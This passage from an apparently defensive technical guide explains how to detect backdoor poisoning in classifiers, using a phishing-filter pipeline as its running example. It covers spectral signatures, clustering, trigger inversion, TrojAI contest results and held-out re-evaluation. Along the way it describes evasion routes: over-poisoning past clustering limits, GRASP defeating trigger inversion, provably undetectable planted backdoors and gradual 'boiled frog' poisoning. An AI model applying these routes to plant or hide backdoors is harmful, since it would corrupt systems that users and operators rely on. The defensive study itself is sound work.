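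The table adds two variations. In one, the attacker sends eight poisoned messages instead of two. In the other, the trigger has a weaker effect and the two poisoned messages have activations (2, 2).

| Messages labelled "legitimate" | Score of an ordinary message | Score of a poisoned message | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary, 2 poisoned | 1 | 16 | 20%, flagged |
| 8 ordinary, 8 poisoned | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50%, not flagged |
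| 8 ordinary, 2 with a weak trigger | 1 | 0 | 40%, not flagged |

With eight poisoned messages, the average lies halfway between the groups, so every message has the same score even though the groups are as far apart as before. With the weak trigger, the ordinary messages vary more along the first unit than the poison does along the second. The direction v is then unrelated to the poison, and the poisoned messages get the lowest scores.

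### The aegis-scan experiment

Both kinds of failure also occur in real networks. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the two checks with aegis-scan, an open-source program, on two datasets. PneumoniaMNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and CIFAR-10 contains pictures in ten classes. In the poisoned runs, the program put a white 3 × 3 square near the corner of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pictures and labeled them all as one target class. Tamang ran each poisoning rate and an unpoisoned control on both datasets with five random seeds, for a total of 40 runs.

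| Dataset | Poison rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Poison that clustering found | Spectral ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% | – | – |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 100.0% | 75.6% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
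| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 76.8% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 76.2% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 76.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The ROC AUC here measures how well the scores separate poisoned from unpoisoned pictures, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy is low, at 75.6%, mainly because one run reached only 46.8%, for reasons Tamang could not establish.

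The results at 1% poison show why a company might want such a check. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 91.7% of triggered test pictures, while clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.8%. That drop is about as large as normal variation between random seeds, so the model would probably have passed an accuracy test. Clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned pictures.

At 10% poison on CIFAR-10, clustering found none. It flagged none of the 50,000 pictures in any of the five runs, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang's explanation begins with how much of the target class is poisoned. Let q be the target class's original share of the dataset and p the share of the dataset that the attacker relabels. The class grows from q to q + p, so the poisoned share of the class is

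p / (p + q)

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data. With p = q = 0.10, the poisoned share of the class is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. The program flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class, so it would ignore the poisoned half. At 5% poison, the share is 33%, just under the limit, and clustering still worked. Tamang did not inspect the clusters the program ignored, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

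If it is right, an attacker can escape this check by adding more poison. The share exceeds 35% once p is more than 0.54 times q. The phishing company is fairly safe, because it has only two classes. If half of its messages are legitimate, a client that controls 5% of the data and relabels all of it would contribute only 9% of the legitimate class. But in a classifier with 100 equal classes, the attacker can exceed 35% by relabeling slightly more than 0.5% of the data.

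Raising the limit to 50% would not help, because the smaller of two clusters never exceeds 50%, so the program would flag every class. Counting labels is more useful. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the target class doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 pictures, which the label-balance test described earlier would detect. With 100 classes, the target class would still grow by more than half.

Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral scores, which don't depend on the 35% limit, failed. The second row of the toy example suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so their projections differ only in sign, and squaring removes that difference. Anyone with the saved activations could test this by plotting the projections before squaring them, and two separate humps would confirm it.

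Some of the decline at lower poison rates comes from the program's design. It replaces each score with its percentile within its class, so the top tenth of an unpoisoned class ranks as high as the top tenth of the poisoned one. On PneumoniaMNIST at 10% poison, even a perfect ranking within the target class would give a ROC AUC of 0.900, close to the measured 0.894. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, a perfect ranking would give 0.778, but the program measured 0.545 because it failed to separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones in the target class.

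The study aimed to combine the two checks. Averaging their results gave a ROC AUC of at least 0.996 on PneumoniaMNIST and about 0.965 on CIFAR-10 at the two lower poison rates. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the average was no better than the spectral score alone, because clustering contributed nothing. A stricter rule flagged a picture only if clustering had flagged it and its spectral score was in the top 10% of its class. In one PneumoniaMNIST run, the target class held 1,449 pictures, so this rule could flag at most 145. It flagged 145 of the 235 poisoned pictures, while clustering alone had found all 235.

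Clustering also produced false alarms in runs without poison. It flagged nothing in the five clean PneumoniaMNIST runs, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 1,731 pictures in one clean run (3.46% of the training set) and 1,499 in another (3.00%). If all the flagged pictures in each run came from a single class, they would make up 34.6% and 30.0% of that class, so one class may have split naturally into groups of unequal size, with the smaller one just inside the limit. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a pipeline that quarantined a model whenever clustering flagged anything would have stopped two of the five clean CIFAR-10 models.

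This is a small study by one author, who tested one compact network on small images with a conspicuous trigger. The simulated attacker did not try to evade either check.

### Triggers that leave weaker traces

Other studies used less obvious triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks*, clustering cannot separate the two groups well when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned pictures that had no visible trigger or wrong label. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 pictures, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. The activations of the poisoned pictures overlapped with those of the ordinary ones, as in the last row of the toy example.

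Instead of comparing cluster sizes, an operator can also judge a split by its Silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two clusters are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested this on sets of clean pictures and on sets that also contained pictures with a trigger. The two kinds of set had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored among the highest, so no cut-off would have separated them well.

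Attackers may need to poison only a small share of the training data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process program code, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. The researchers warn that developers might prefer the model trained on poisoned data.

### Trigger inversion

A company that buys a finished model, or has deleted the training data, can't use either check. Trigger inversion needs only the model and some clean inputs. The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each class y, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different pictures to y:

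minimise Σₓ ℓ(y; (1 − m) · x + m · t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean pictures x. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and t is the pattern that replaces the masked pixels. The loss ℓ is low when the model outputs y, ‖m‖₁ measures the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

Making a sound model classify any picture as a dog should require a fairly large change to the picture, but a backdoor makes a small change enough. If nine of ten classes need masks of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 10, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. The search for these masks also gives the investigator a reconstructed trigger, which is far better evidence than a high anomaly score. But the comparison needs several classes, and the phishing classifier has only two, so the company would have to compare its results with those for earlier models.

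The method mainly assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same every time. An attacker can violate this assumption by applying a colour filter to the whole picture or by using several triggers for one class. The search can also be slow because it has to run for every class. In object detection, where a model labels many regions of a picture, Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, while the contest in which researchers wanted to use them allowed ten minutes.

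These figures come from Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, who also describe several successors:

- *K-Arm* doesn't complete the search for every class. It keeps switching to the class whose mask is shrinking most promisingly, which cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%.
- *Ex-Ray* deals with false alarms. A small change can turn one class into another because the two really do differ by little. Ex-Ray compares the features of the reconstructed trigger with the natural differences between the two classes, and dismisses the trigger if they largely match.
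- *FeatureRE* and *UNICORN* look for triggers that don't correspond to a fixed patch of pixels, such as a change of image style. FeatureRE detected backdoors with 93% accuracy across several datasets and attacks.
- *PICCOLO* works on text classifiers. A program can't change a word gradually, as it can a pixel, so PICCOLO searches over probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the likely words. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC AUC was around 0.9.

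Attackers have adapted as well. Trigger inversion finds a trigger by following the gradient towards it, which works because a backdoored model's answers change little when the trigger changes slightly. GRASP, an attack from the same research programme, alters the training so that the gradient no longer leads to the trigger, and so evades scanners that rely on trigger inversion.

### What TrojAI found

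The largest body of evidence on scanning finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020 and ran a series of contests in which teams submitted scanners to detect backdoors in models the teams hadn't seen. Finding poisoned examples in training data was largely outside the programme's scope, so its results don't measure how well spectral signatures or activation clustering work.

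The teams settled on two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. One example from the University of California, San Diego uses the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. A backdoor's target class has to accept any input with the trigger, so its weights tend to add up to more than those of other classes. Suppose nine of ten rows have sums between 3 and 4 and the tenth has a sum of 7. Dixon's Q, a test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

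Q = (7 − 4) / (7 − 3) = 0.75

This is high for ten values, so the scanner would flag the model. Such tests take almost no time, but most forms of weight analysis need many clean and backdoored models for calibration and become less reliable as models grow.

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach. The table gives its best results for several kinds of model.

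| Models in the contest | Date | Best ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Text classifiers that judge sentiment | March and April 2021 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 and February 2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Classifiers of Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |

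Results depended heavily on the method. In the February 2021 image contest, one team's trigger inversion scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61.

Even a scanner with a score near the top of this range could produce mostly false alarms in a pipeline, because few models there will contain a backdoor, whereas about half of those in the published TrojAI evaluations did. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 10% of clean ones, which corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 0.96 if the scores follow normal distributions. If one model in 100 is backdoored, then among 1,000 models the scanner will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 is real. The phishing company trains one model a week, so it would still get only about five false alarms a year, and analysts could probably investigate them all.

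Some false alarms come from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to answer "cow" whenever a picture contains grass, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Researchers found patches that changed the answers of unpoisoned object detectors more than half the time. A real backdoor can look much the same, because a scanner often recovers only an approximate trigger, which may work just 50% to 70% of the time. Since natural trojans are also weaknesses, such an alarm may be worth investigating even if nobody attacked the model.

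Several scanners also did much worse when the organisers ran them on models from image contests other than the one they were built for, although at least one team's later scanners worked across more contests. The network architecture or source dataset made little difference to many scanners, but they were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the type of trigger.

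A company that retrains the same kind of model every week can calibrate a scanner on its own architecture and settings, but it would have to repeat the calibration whenever an engineer changes the learning rate. Training 100 calibration models at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours on one machine. One TrojAI team reported that its scanner's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of models it learned from.

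In a test on question-answering models, the typical scanner detected weak backdoors almost as well as strong ones. The contests normally included only models whose backdoors worked reliably, so the organisers ran this test separately. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of strength, compared with at least 0.75 in the original contest, but the median scanner's ROC AUC fell by less than 0.05. Results for large language models were much less consistent.

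### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

TrojAI tested scanners against known attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical scanner would ever find. In all of these settings, the attacker trains the model. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

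One construction works for any classifier and uses the digital signatures described earlier. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Without the private key, the bank could test the model for years and never find an input that activates the backdoor. The proof of this assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. But the construction hides the backdoor only from someone limited to querying the model, and an expert who examined the network's structure might notice the extra component.

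Another construction also withstands that examination. It applies to two simple types of network with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random at the start and never changed. The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and data, but draws those weights from a slightly different distribution so that they contain a hidden direction, which serves as the key. In the version with cosine units, adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every unit's output and therefore the model's answer.

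No efficient algorithm can distinguish this backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as does much of modern cryptography. If they are hard, spectral signatures must fail on such a model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that this backdoor survives ordinary deep learning, in which training goes on to adjust the weights of every layer.

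The theorem matters to the phishing company if it outsources training or if an insider can tamper with its training job. The company can defend against the attack on random numbers by drawing the random seed itself and checking that a standard generator turns that seed into the starting weights used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a more general version of this defence, in which the trainer must prove that it followed the agreed procedure and used properly generated random numbers.

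A dishonest client is in a much weaker position because it can only send examples, and the theorem gives no way to plant an undetectable backdoor that way. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. That is weak support, because those signatures did poorly on hidden triggers and on the half-poisoned CIFAR-10 class.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) makes a more careful argument about attackers who work only through labels. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor with 500 labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The backdoor then activates on new inputs that contain the trigger and not on others, so the training procedure has in effect learned to recognise the trigger. A defender with 500 similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, could run the same procedure and get an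 equally good trigger detector. So if a rule for recognising triggers is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model through labels either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers made of 16 numbers. In one version, an input was a trigger if the number in a secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attacker's and the defender's models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, so the attacker had no working backdoor.

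The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. The phishing-filter company has none until someone reports a message that got through, and it would need many more than one. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule from such examples, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker crafts to carry information about the trigger, so both proofs may fail to cover a client who sends correctly labelled but carefully altered messages.

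## What can re-evaluation on a clean held-out dataset show, and how often should it run?

Spectral signatures and trigger inversion look for signs of particular attacks, while re-evaluation measures a model's overall performance. The phishing company runs each new model on a clean held-out dataset, a set of labelled messages from a trusted source that are never used in training, and compares the score with an earlier model's. This detects any poisoning that makes the model much worse on ordinary mail, without anyone having to guess how the attack works. The smallest loss it can detect depends on the quality and number of the messages.

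### Building the dataset

The company should draw the held-out messages at random from the live mail of all 20 clients and have its own analysts label them. If the messages came from the clients' weekly batches, a dishonest client could supply both the poisoned training data and the data used to test for it. Two analysts label each message without seeing the client's label or each other's, and a third settles disagreements. At 20 seconds a message, labeling 10,000 messages takes each of the first two analysts about 56 hours.

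A random sample may contain very little phishing, and a useless model can score high accuracy on such a sample. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five kinds of classifier on network traffic from smart devices and changed varying shares of the labels at random. One classifier, a decision tree that grows as data arrives, scored 94.2% both with correct labels and with 40% of them changed, but 5.8% with all of them changed. A model that gave every record the same label would get these scores, so the tree had probably learned only which class was more common.

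The company can avoid this by adding phishing messages until it has about 5,000 of each kind, and by recording recall and the false positive rate separately. It should measure both at the threshold the live filter will use. In the malware-feed experiment described earlier, recall fell by almost nine percentage points while ROC AUC hardly changed.

The held-out messages must also not appear in the training data. Phishers send the same text to thousands of people, so a client's batch may well contain near-copies of held-out messages. A model can memorise the right answers to those and keep its score while it gets worse on other mail. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to keep training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap. When the pipeline finds a match, it should remove the training copy. If it removed the held-out one, a client could delete test messages of its choice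 by submitting copies of them. Near-copies within the held-out dataset are also a problem, because a hundred copies of one message provide little more evidence than one.

Finally, the dataset needs an owner outside the development team. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) separates an integration team, which provides the test set and sets the required reliability, from a development team, which submits models. The access controls described earlier stop an insider from editing the dataset, and a separate owner also protects it from an honest developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes.

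### How many labels does the test need?

The ease.ml/ci system, whose rule for close calls appeared earlier, lets a team write test conditions with three quantities:

- n, the accuracy of the new model
- o, the accuracy of the old model
- d, the share of messages on which the two models give different answers

Measuring d requires no labels. A team might set a minimum for n, a maximum for the drop in accuracy o − n, or a maximum for d. Renggli and colleagues found that their users often combined a limit on d with a required gain in accuracy, because a sudden change in a product's behavior causes trouble even if the product is better on average.

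The number of labels follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For m independently drawn messages, the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

e^(−2mε²)

Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 99.99% reliability (δ = 0.0001), m = 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels. Making failure ten times less likely adds about 11,500 labels, but halving the tolerance quadruples the total.

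If the team tests 32 models on the same messages, the system has 32 chances to be wrong. It can keep the overall failure probability at δ by allowing each test a failure probability of only δ/32, which raises the number of labels needed to about 63,000. This works as long as the developers don't learn the results. In ease.ml/ci, the system can provisionally accept every model and send the results to an email address that the developers cannot read.

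When developers learn whether each model passed, they change settings after a failure and keep whatever passes. This selects models that happen to suit the messages in the test set, so their scores overstate how well they will do on other mail. After 32 results, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led to a different model. The guarantee has to cover all of them, so each test may be wrong with a probability of only δ/2³². The number of labels required depends on the logarithm of this probability, so it rises only to about 157,000. A fresh test set for each of the 32 models would require about two million labels in total.

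In this basic version, comparing two models takes at least four times as many labels as evaluating one, because the system estimates n and o separately and gives each estimate half the tolerance.

| Tests on the same messages | Labels to measure n | Labels to measure n − o |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 | 198,000 |
| 32 models, results withheld | 63,000 | 267,000 |
| 32 models, pass or fail disclosed each time | 157,000 | 642,000 |

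In their later overview, Renggli and colleagues call it a limitation that the calculation treats developers as if they were trying to beat the test. That assumption is more reasonable for a poisoning check, because a dishonest client can often send a few test messages to find out whether a new model has gone live, and so whether last week's poison passed the check.

As a compromise, the team can let the developers learn of every failure but replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so there is one possible history at each step and 63,000 labels are enough. This suits a team waiting for one big improvement, but the phishing company would have to pay for a new test set almost every week, because nearly every Sunday's model should pass. When a test set reaches its limit, ease.ml/ci prompts the team for a new one, and the developers can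 use the old messages for tuning.

### Reducing the number of labels

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. Most of the figures in the table are well above this range, so the researchers looked for ways to use fewer labels in the common case where the new model resembles the old one.

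If two models disagree on at most 10% of messages, the difference between their accuracies varies much less from sample to sample than either accuracy does in the worst case. The system first uses unlabelled messages to check that disagreement is within this limit, then applies Bennett's inequality, which accounts for the smaller variation. For 32 comparisons with a one-point tolerance, this cuts the number of labels needed from 267,000 to 29,000 if developers don't see the results, and from 642,000 to 67,000 if they do.

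Labelling only the messages on which the models disagree reduces the work further. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the message adds nothing to n − o. About 2,200 labels are then enough for each new model, and labelling them takes about three hours at five seconds each.

The phishing company can use the same idea on its 10,000 held-out messages. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 200 of them, and that the new model is right on 70 and the old one on 130. Then

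n − o = (70 − 130) / 10,000 = −0.6 percentage points

If the models were equally good, this difference would have a standard error of about √200, or 14 messages, which is 0.14 points. A loss of 0.6 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and it falls in the range where the company's third gate quarantines the model.

Hoeffding's inequality also covers the worst case, a model with accuracy near 50%, where accuracy is hardest to measure. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a requirement of about 4,000 labels instead of 46,000. With 10,000 messages, the company can measure such a model's accuracy to within about 0.6 points at 99.99% reliability, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee only 2.1 points.

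Renggli and colleagues tested their system on eight successive models from a public competition to recognise emotions in text messages. With a two-point tolerance, the basic method would have needed 44,268 labels. With the label savings, the 5,509 available test messages were enough, provided developers saw no results. The system kept the seventh model instead of the eighth, which was consistent with their test accuracy. None of the models was poisoned, so the experiment supports the statistics but doesn't show how well such a test catches an attack.

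### Damage that the average hides

Suppose an attacker wants to get phishing messages that imitate one particular bank past the filter, and that these make up 0.1% of the held-out dataset. If the new model misses every one of them, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. Resolving a difference that small with Hoeffding's inequality takes

9.21 / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 4.6 million labels

At five seconds a label, that is about 6,400 hours of work. Analysts have far less to label if they label only the messages on which the models disagree. If the models disagree on 2% of messages, Bennett's inequality reduces the requirement to about 375,000 messages, and analysts need to label about 7,500 of them.

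Even a perfect measurement of a small drop in accuracy would not show that the data had been poisoned, because two sound training runs with different random seeds can easily differ by more than 0.1 points. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for developers, recommends averaging several runs, which reduces this variation but multiplies the training time. The company would then know that accuracy had fallen slightly, but not what had caused the fall.

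An experiment in *MetaPoison* (2020) shows that a targeted attack can have no visible effect on average accuracy. The researchers trained 72 image classifiers on clean data, 72 with 0.5% poison and 72 with 5%, each with a different random seed. The validation accuracy curves for the three groups were indistinguishable, levelling off at about 80%. But the groups separated clearly when the researchers measured how close each model was to giving the attacker's answer on the target picture, a test that requires knowing which picture the attacker chose.

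A backdoor can leave the score almost unchanged if no held-out message contains the trigger, as in the spam-filter example at the start. A larger dataset from the same source doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in that source.

### Testing groups, particular messages and known triggers

The company can recover some of this lost sensitivity by reporting results for each group of messages, such as those that imitate banks, parcel services or the client's own managers. By Hoeffding's inequality, 461 labels are enough to measure one group's accuracy to within ten points at 99.99% reliability, which is precise enough to notice a total failure. With 50 groups, each test must be more reliable to keep the overall chance of error the same, so each group needs 656 labels, or about 33,000 in all.

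Small groups cause false alarms if the company ignores these numbers. Its third gate quarantines a model that loses more than three points in any group, and in a group of 50 messages, two extra mistakes are enough. The groups also have to match the attack. If the attacker's messages make up a tenth of the "banks" group, getting them all wrong lowers that group's score by ten points, but if they are spread over 20 groups, the drop may not stand out in any of them.

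For the most important cases, the company can keep a list of messages that every model must classify correctly, such as the phishing messages behind last year's incidents and a few imitations of each client's bank. The gate would identify each newly misclassified message on the list instead of averaging the errors into a score. Such a list covers only what its writers thought of. Breck, Cai and colleagues, who drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine-learning systems at Google, point out that it is difficult to write specific tests without knowing in advance exactly how a model should behave. The target may also be a message that nobody has written yet, as in the focused attack on SpamBayes.

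Testing for a known trigger is simple and needs no new labels. The company measures the attack success rate of the suspected phrase on 1,000 held-out phishing messages. Checking 100 phrases from earlier incidents and published attacks takes 100,000 classifications. This won't find an unknown phrase, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million phrases even at a length of two words.

A trigger test also needs a control, because some changes fool even an unpoisoned model. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) calculated small changes that make malicious programs look harmless and used them as a backdoor trigger. On Android apps, changing 50 features got 72% of malicious apps past an unpoisoned classifier and 88% past one trained with 4,000 poisoned examples, so poison accounts for only part of the attack's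 success. With the largest changes to Windows programs, the success rate was 100% whether or not the classifier was poisoned. The phishing company should therefore run every trigger test on the reference model as well and compare the success rates.

### When to run the evaluation

If neither the model nor the held-out dataset has changed, running the evaluation again should give the same score. A different score would point to tampering or a fault in the software that serves the model. Both are worth checking for, but comparing hashes is quicker, and sending a few hundred stored messages through the live service will show whether its answers still match the recorded ones. Running the whole evaluation every night on an unchanged model would add almost nothing. It may even be harmful if the identical good results persuade people that the company is checking for poison every day.

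An evaluation can reveal new damage only if there is a new model or new labelled examples. This suggests the following schedule for the phishing company.

| When | Models to run | Messages | What the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every training run, before release | New model, current model, reference model | Whole held-out dataset, target list and trigger tests | Damage from training |
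| After a change to the threshold or text-cleaning code | Current model before and after the change | Whole held-out dataset | Damage from the change |
| Every week, with 500 newly labelled messages | Current model, reference model | The new messages | A change in the mail |
| Every hour | Live service | 200 stored messages | Tampering or a serving fault |

If accuracy is 97%, a weekly sample of 500 messages measures it with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Pooling four weeks of samples halves that error, so the company should do this before it reacts to a small fall. It could react sooner by labelling more messages, but not by evaluating the same 500 more often.

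The first row ties evaluation to training runs rather than calendar dates. If a shift in the data triggers each run, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls informed retraining, two new models might come three days or three months apart. An evaluation on the first of every month would then test some models late and others twice.

The NSA and its partners recommend a similar schedule, with validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. They say the interval for routine checks should depend on the application, and they recommend continuous monitoring where discovering a problem late could harm someone, as in health care.

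### Losses that build up over many releases

Suppose the third gate allows accuracy to drop by up to 0.5 percentage points from one release to the next. Twenty releases that each drop 0.5 points would all pass, but accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%. If the gate also compares each new model with a fixed reference model and allows a total drop of one point, it stops the third release.

Google's guide similarly recommends comparing a new model with its predecessor to find sudden drops in quality, and with a fixed threshold to find slow ones. A threshold is simpler than a reference model, but its meaning changes when the company adds fresh messages to the held-out dataset. If this year's phishing is harder to recognise, a sound model may fall below 95%. A reference model would be tested on the same harder messages, so the comparison remains fair. The company can use both, since the threshold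 also shows when the service is no longer good enough for customers, whatever the cause.

The reference model will eventually be too old to be useful. Replacing it automatically every week would mean comparing each new model only with a recent predecessor, which would let small losses build up again. A person should approve each new reference after it has been in service for some months, and the company should keep old references for comparison.

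Attackers have good reason to add poison gradually, because a detector whose baseline comes from recent data adjusts to the poison when each round of data looks much like the last. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) credits Rubinstein and colleagues with the "boiled frog" attack, in which the attacker adds a little more poison at each round of training.

How long the poison stays depends on which data the pipeline keeps. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* contrasts a sliding window, which discards old examples, with retraining on the full history. The phishing company trains on one week of mail, so false labels drop out of training after a week and the attacker has to send them again. In a full-history pipeline, 50 false labels a week add up to 2,600 in a year, although their share of the training data stays the same if clean examples grow at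 the same rate.

*BEBP* (2018) describes a "chronic" attack on systems that detect network intrusions. The attacker adds examples that the current model classifies as normal but that lie close to the boundary between normal and abnormal. Retraining moves the boundary towards the abnormal examples, and the attacker repeats the process with the new model. After several rounds, the system detects far fewer intrusions.

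For example, the attacker might target a phishing filter that keeps its old training data and flags messages with a suspicion score above 50. In the first week, the attacker sends messages labelled legitimate that score between 45 and 49, and retraining moves the limit to 53. In the second week, messages with original scores of 48 to 52 would also pass as legitimate. If each round moves the limit by three points, it reaches 65 after five rounds.

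The attacker's labels never disagree with the latest model, so the second gate will find nothing wrong if its reference model is last week's model. But in the fifth week the attacker's messages have original scores of about 57 to 61, and a reference model from before the attack would classify them as phishing. The company therefore needs the fixed reference for checking incoming labels as well as for comparing finished models.

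A slow attack can also end suddenly. Pang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on models that learn continuously from a stream in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021). During a preparatory phase, the poison changes the model's parameters but keeps its accuracy within the normal range. A final batch then ruins the model in one step, before anyone monitoring it can react. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the attacker interacts with the training process and adapts the data to the state of the model, which a client of the phishing company could not do. The company also tests each model before release, so the gate would block the ruined candidate. A service that updates its live model after every batch lacks this protection.

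*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a repeated attack by how many updates the attacker can poison, how much poison each update may contain, and whether the poison shifts the average of the data or mainly increases its spread. A limit on each batch restricts only the amount of poison per update, while comparison with a fixed reference also restricts the visible damage an attacker can do over many updates. There is still fairly little research on such attacks, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists sequential poisoning that escapes detection as a direction for future work.

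### Has the world changed, or did training damage the model?

Accuracy can fall without poisoning. A model trained on last year's mail gets worse as phishers change their methods and clients change their software, which researchers call drift. The company can distinguish drift from training damage by running an old and a new model on both old and fresh held-out messages and comparing the four scores.

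The old model, which is the reference model, has fixed parameters, so a difference between its scores on old and fresh messages must come from the messages or their labels. A difference between the two models' scores on the old messages must come from training, because both models are scored on the same messages. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Old model, old messages | Old model, fresh messages | New model, old messages | New model, fresh messages |
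|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail has changed, training was sound | 97.0% | 92.3% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| Training damaged the model | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Both | 97.0% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| New model is better on fresh mail, worse on old | 97.0% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Hidden backdoor | 97.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

When re-evaluation shows that training damaged the model, the cause may be an attack, but a mistake in the text-cleaning code or a batch that an honest client labelled carelessly can produce the same scores. The company can rule out the code by retraining the old version on the same data, and it can look for the responsible batch by training without each batch in turn.

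The fourth row is harder to interpret. A company that trains on one week of mail should expect its model to forget phishing campaigns that ended months ago. An attacker who wants to reuse an old campaign would also want the model to forget it, and the overall scores would look the same in both cases. Results by group would show which campaigns the model now misses, and the recent training data might show whether anyone had submitted similar messages as legitimate. If nobody had, ordinary forgetting is the more likely explanation.

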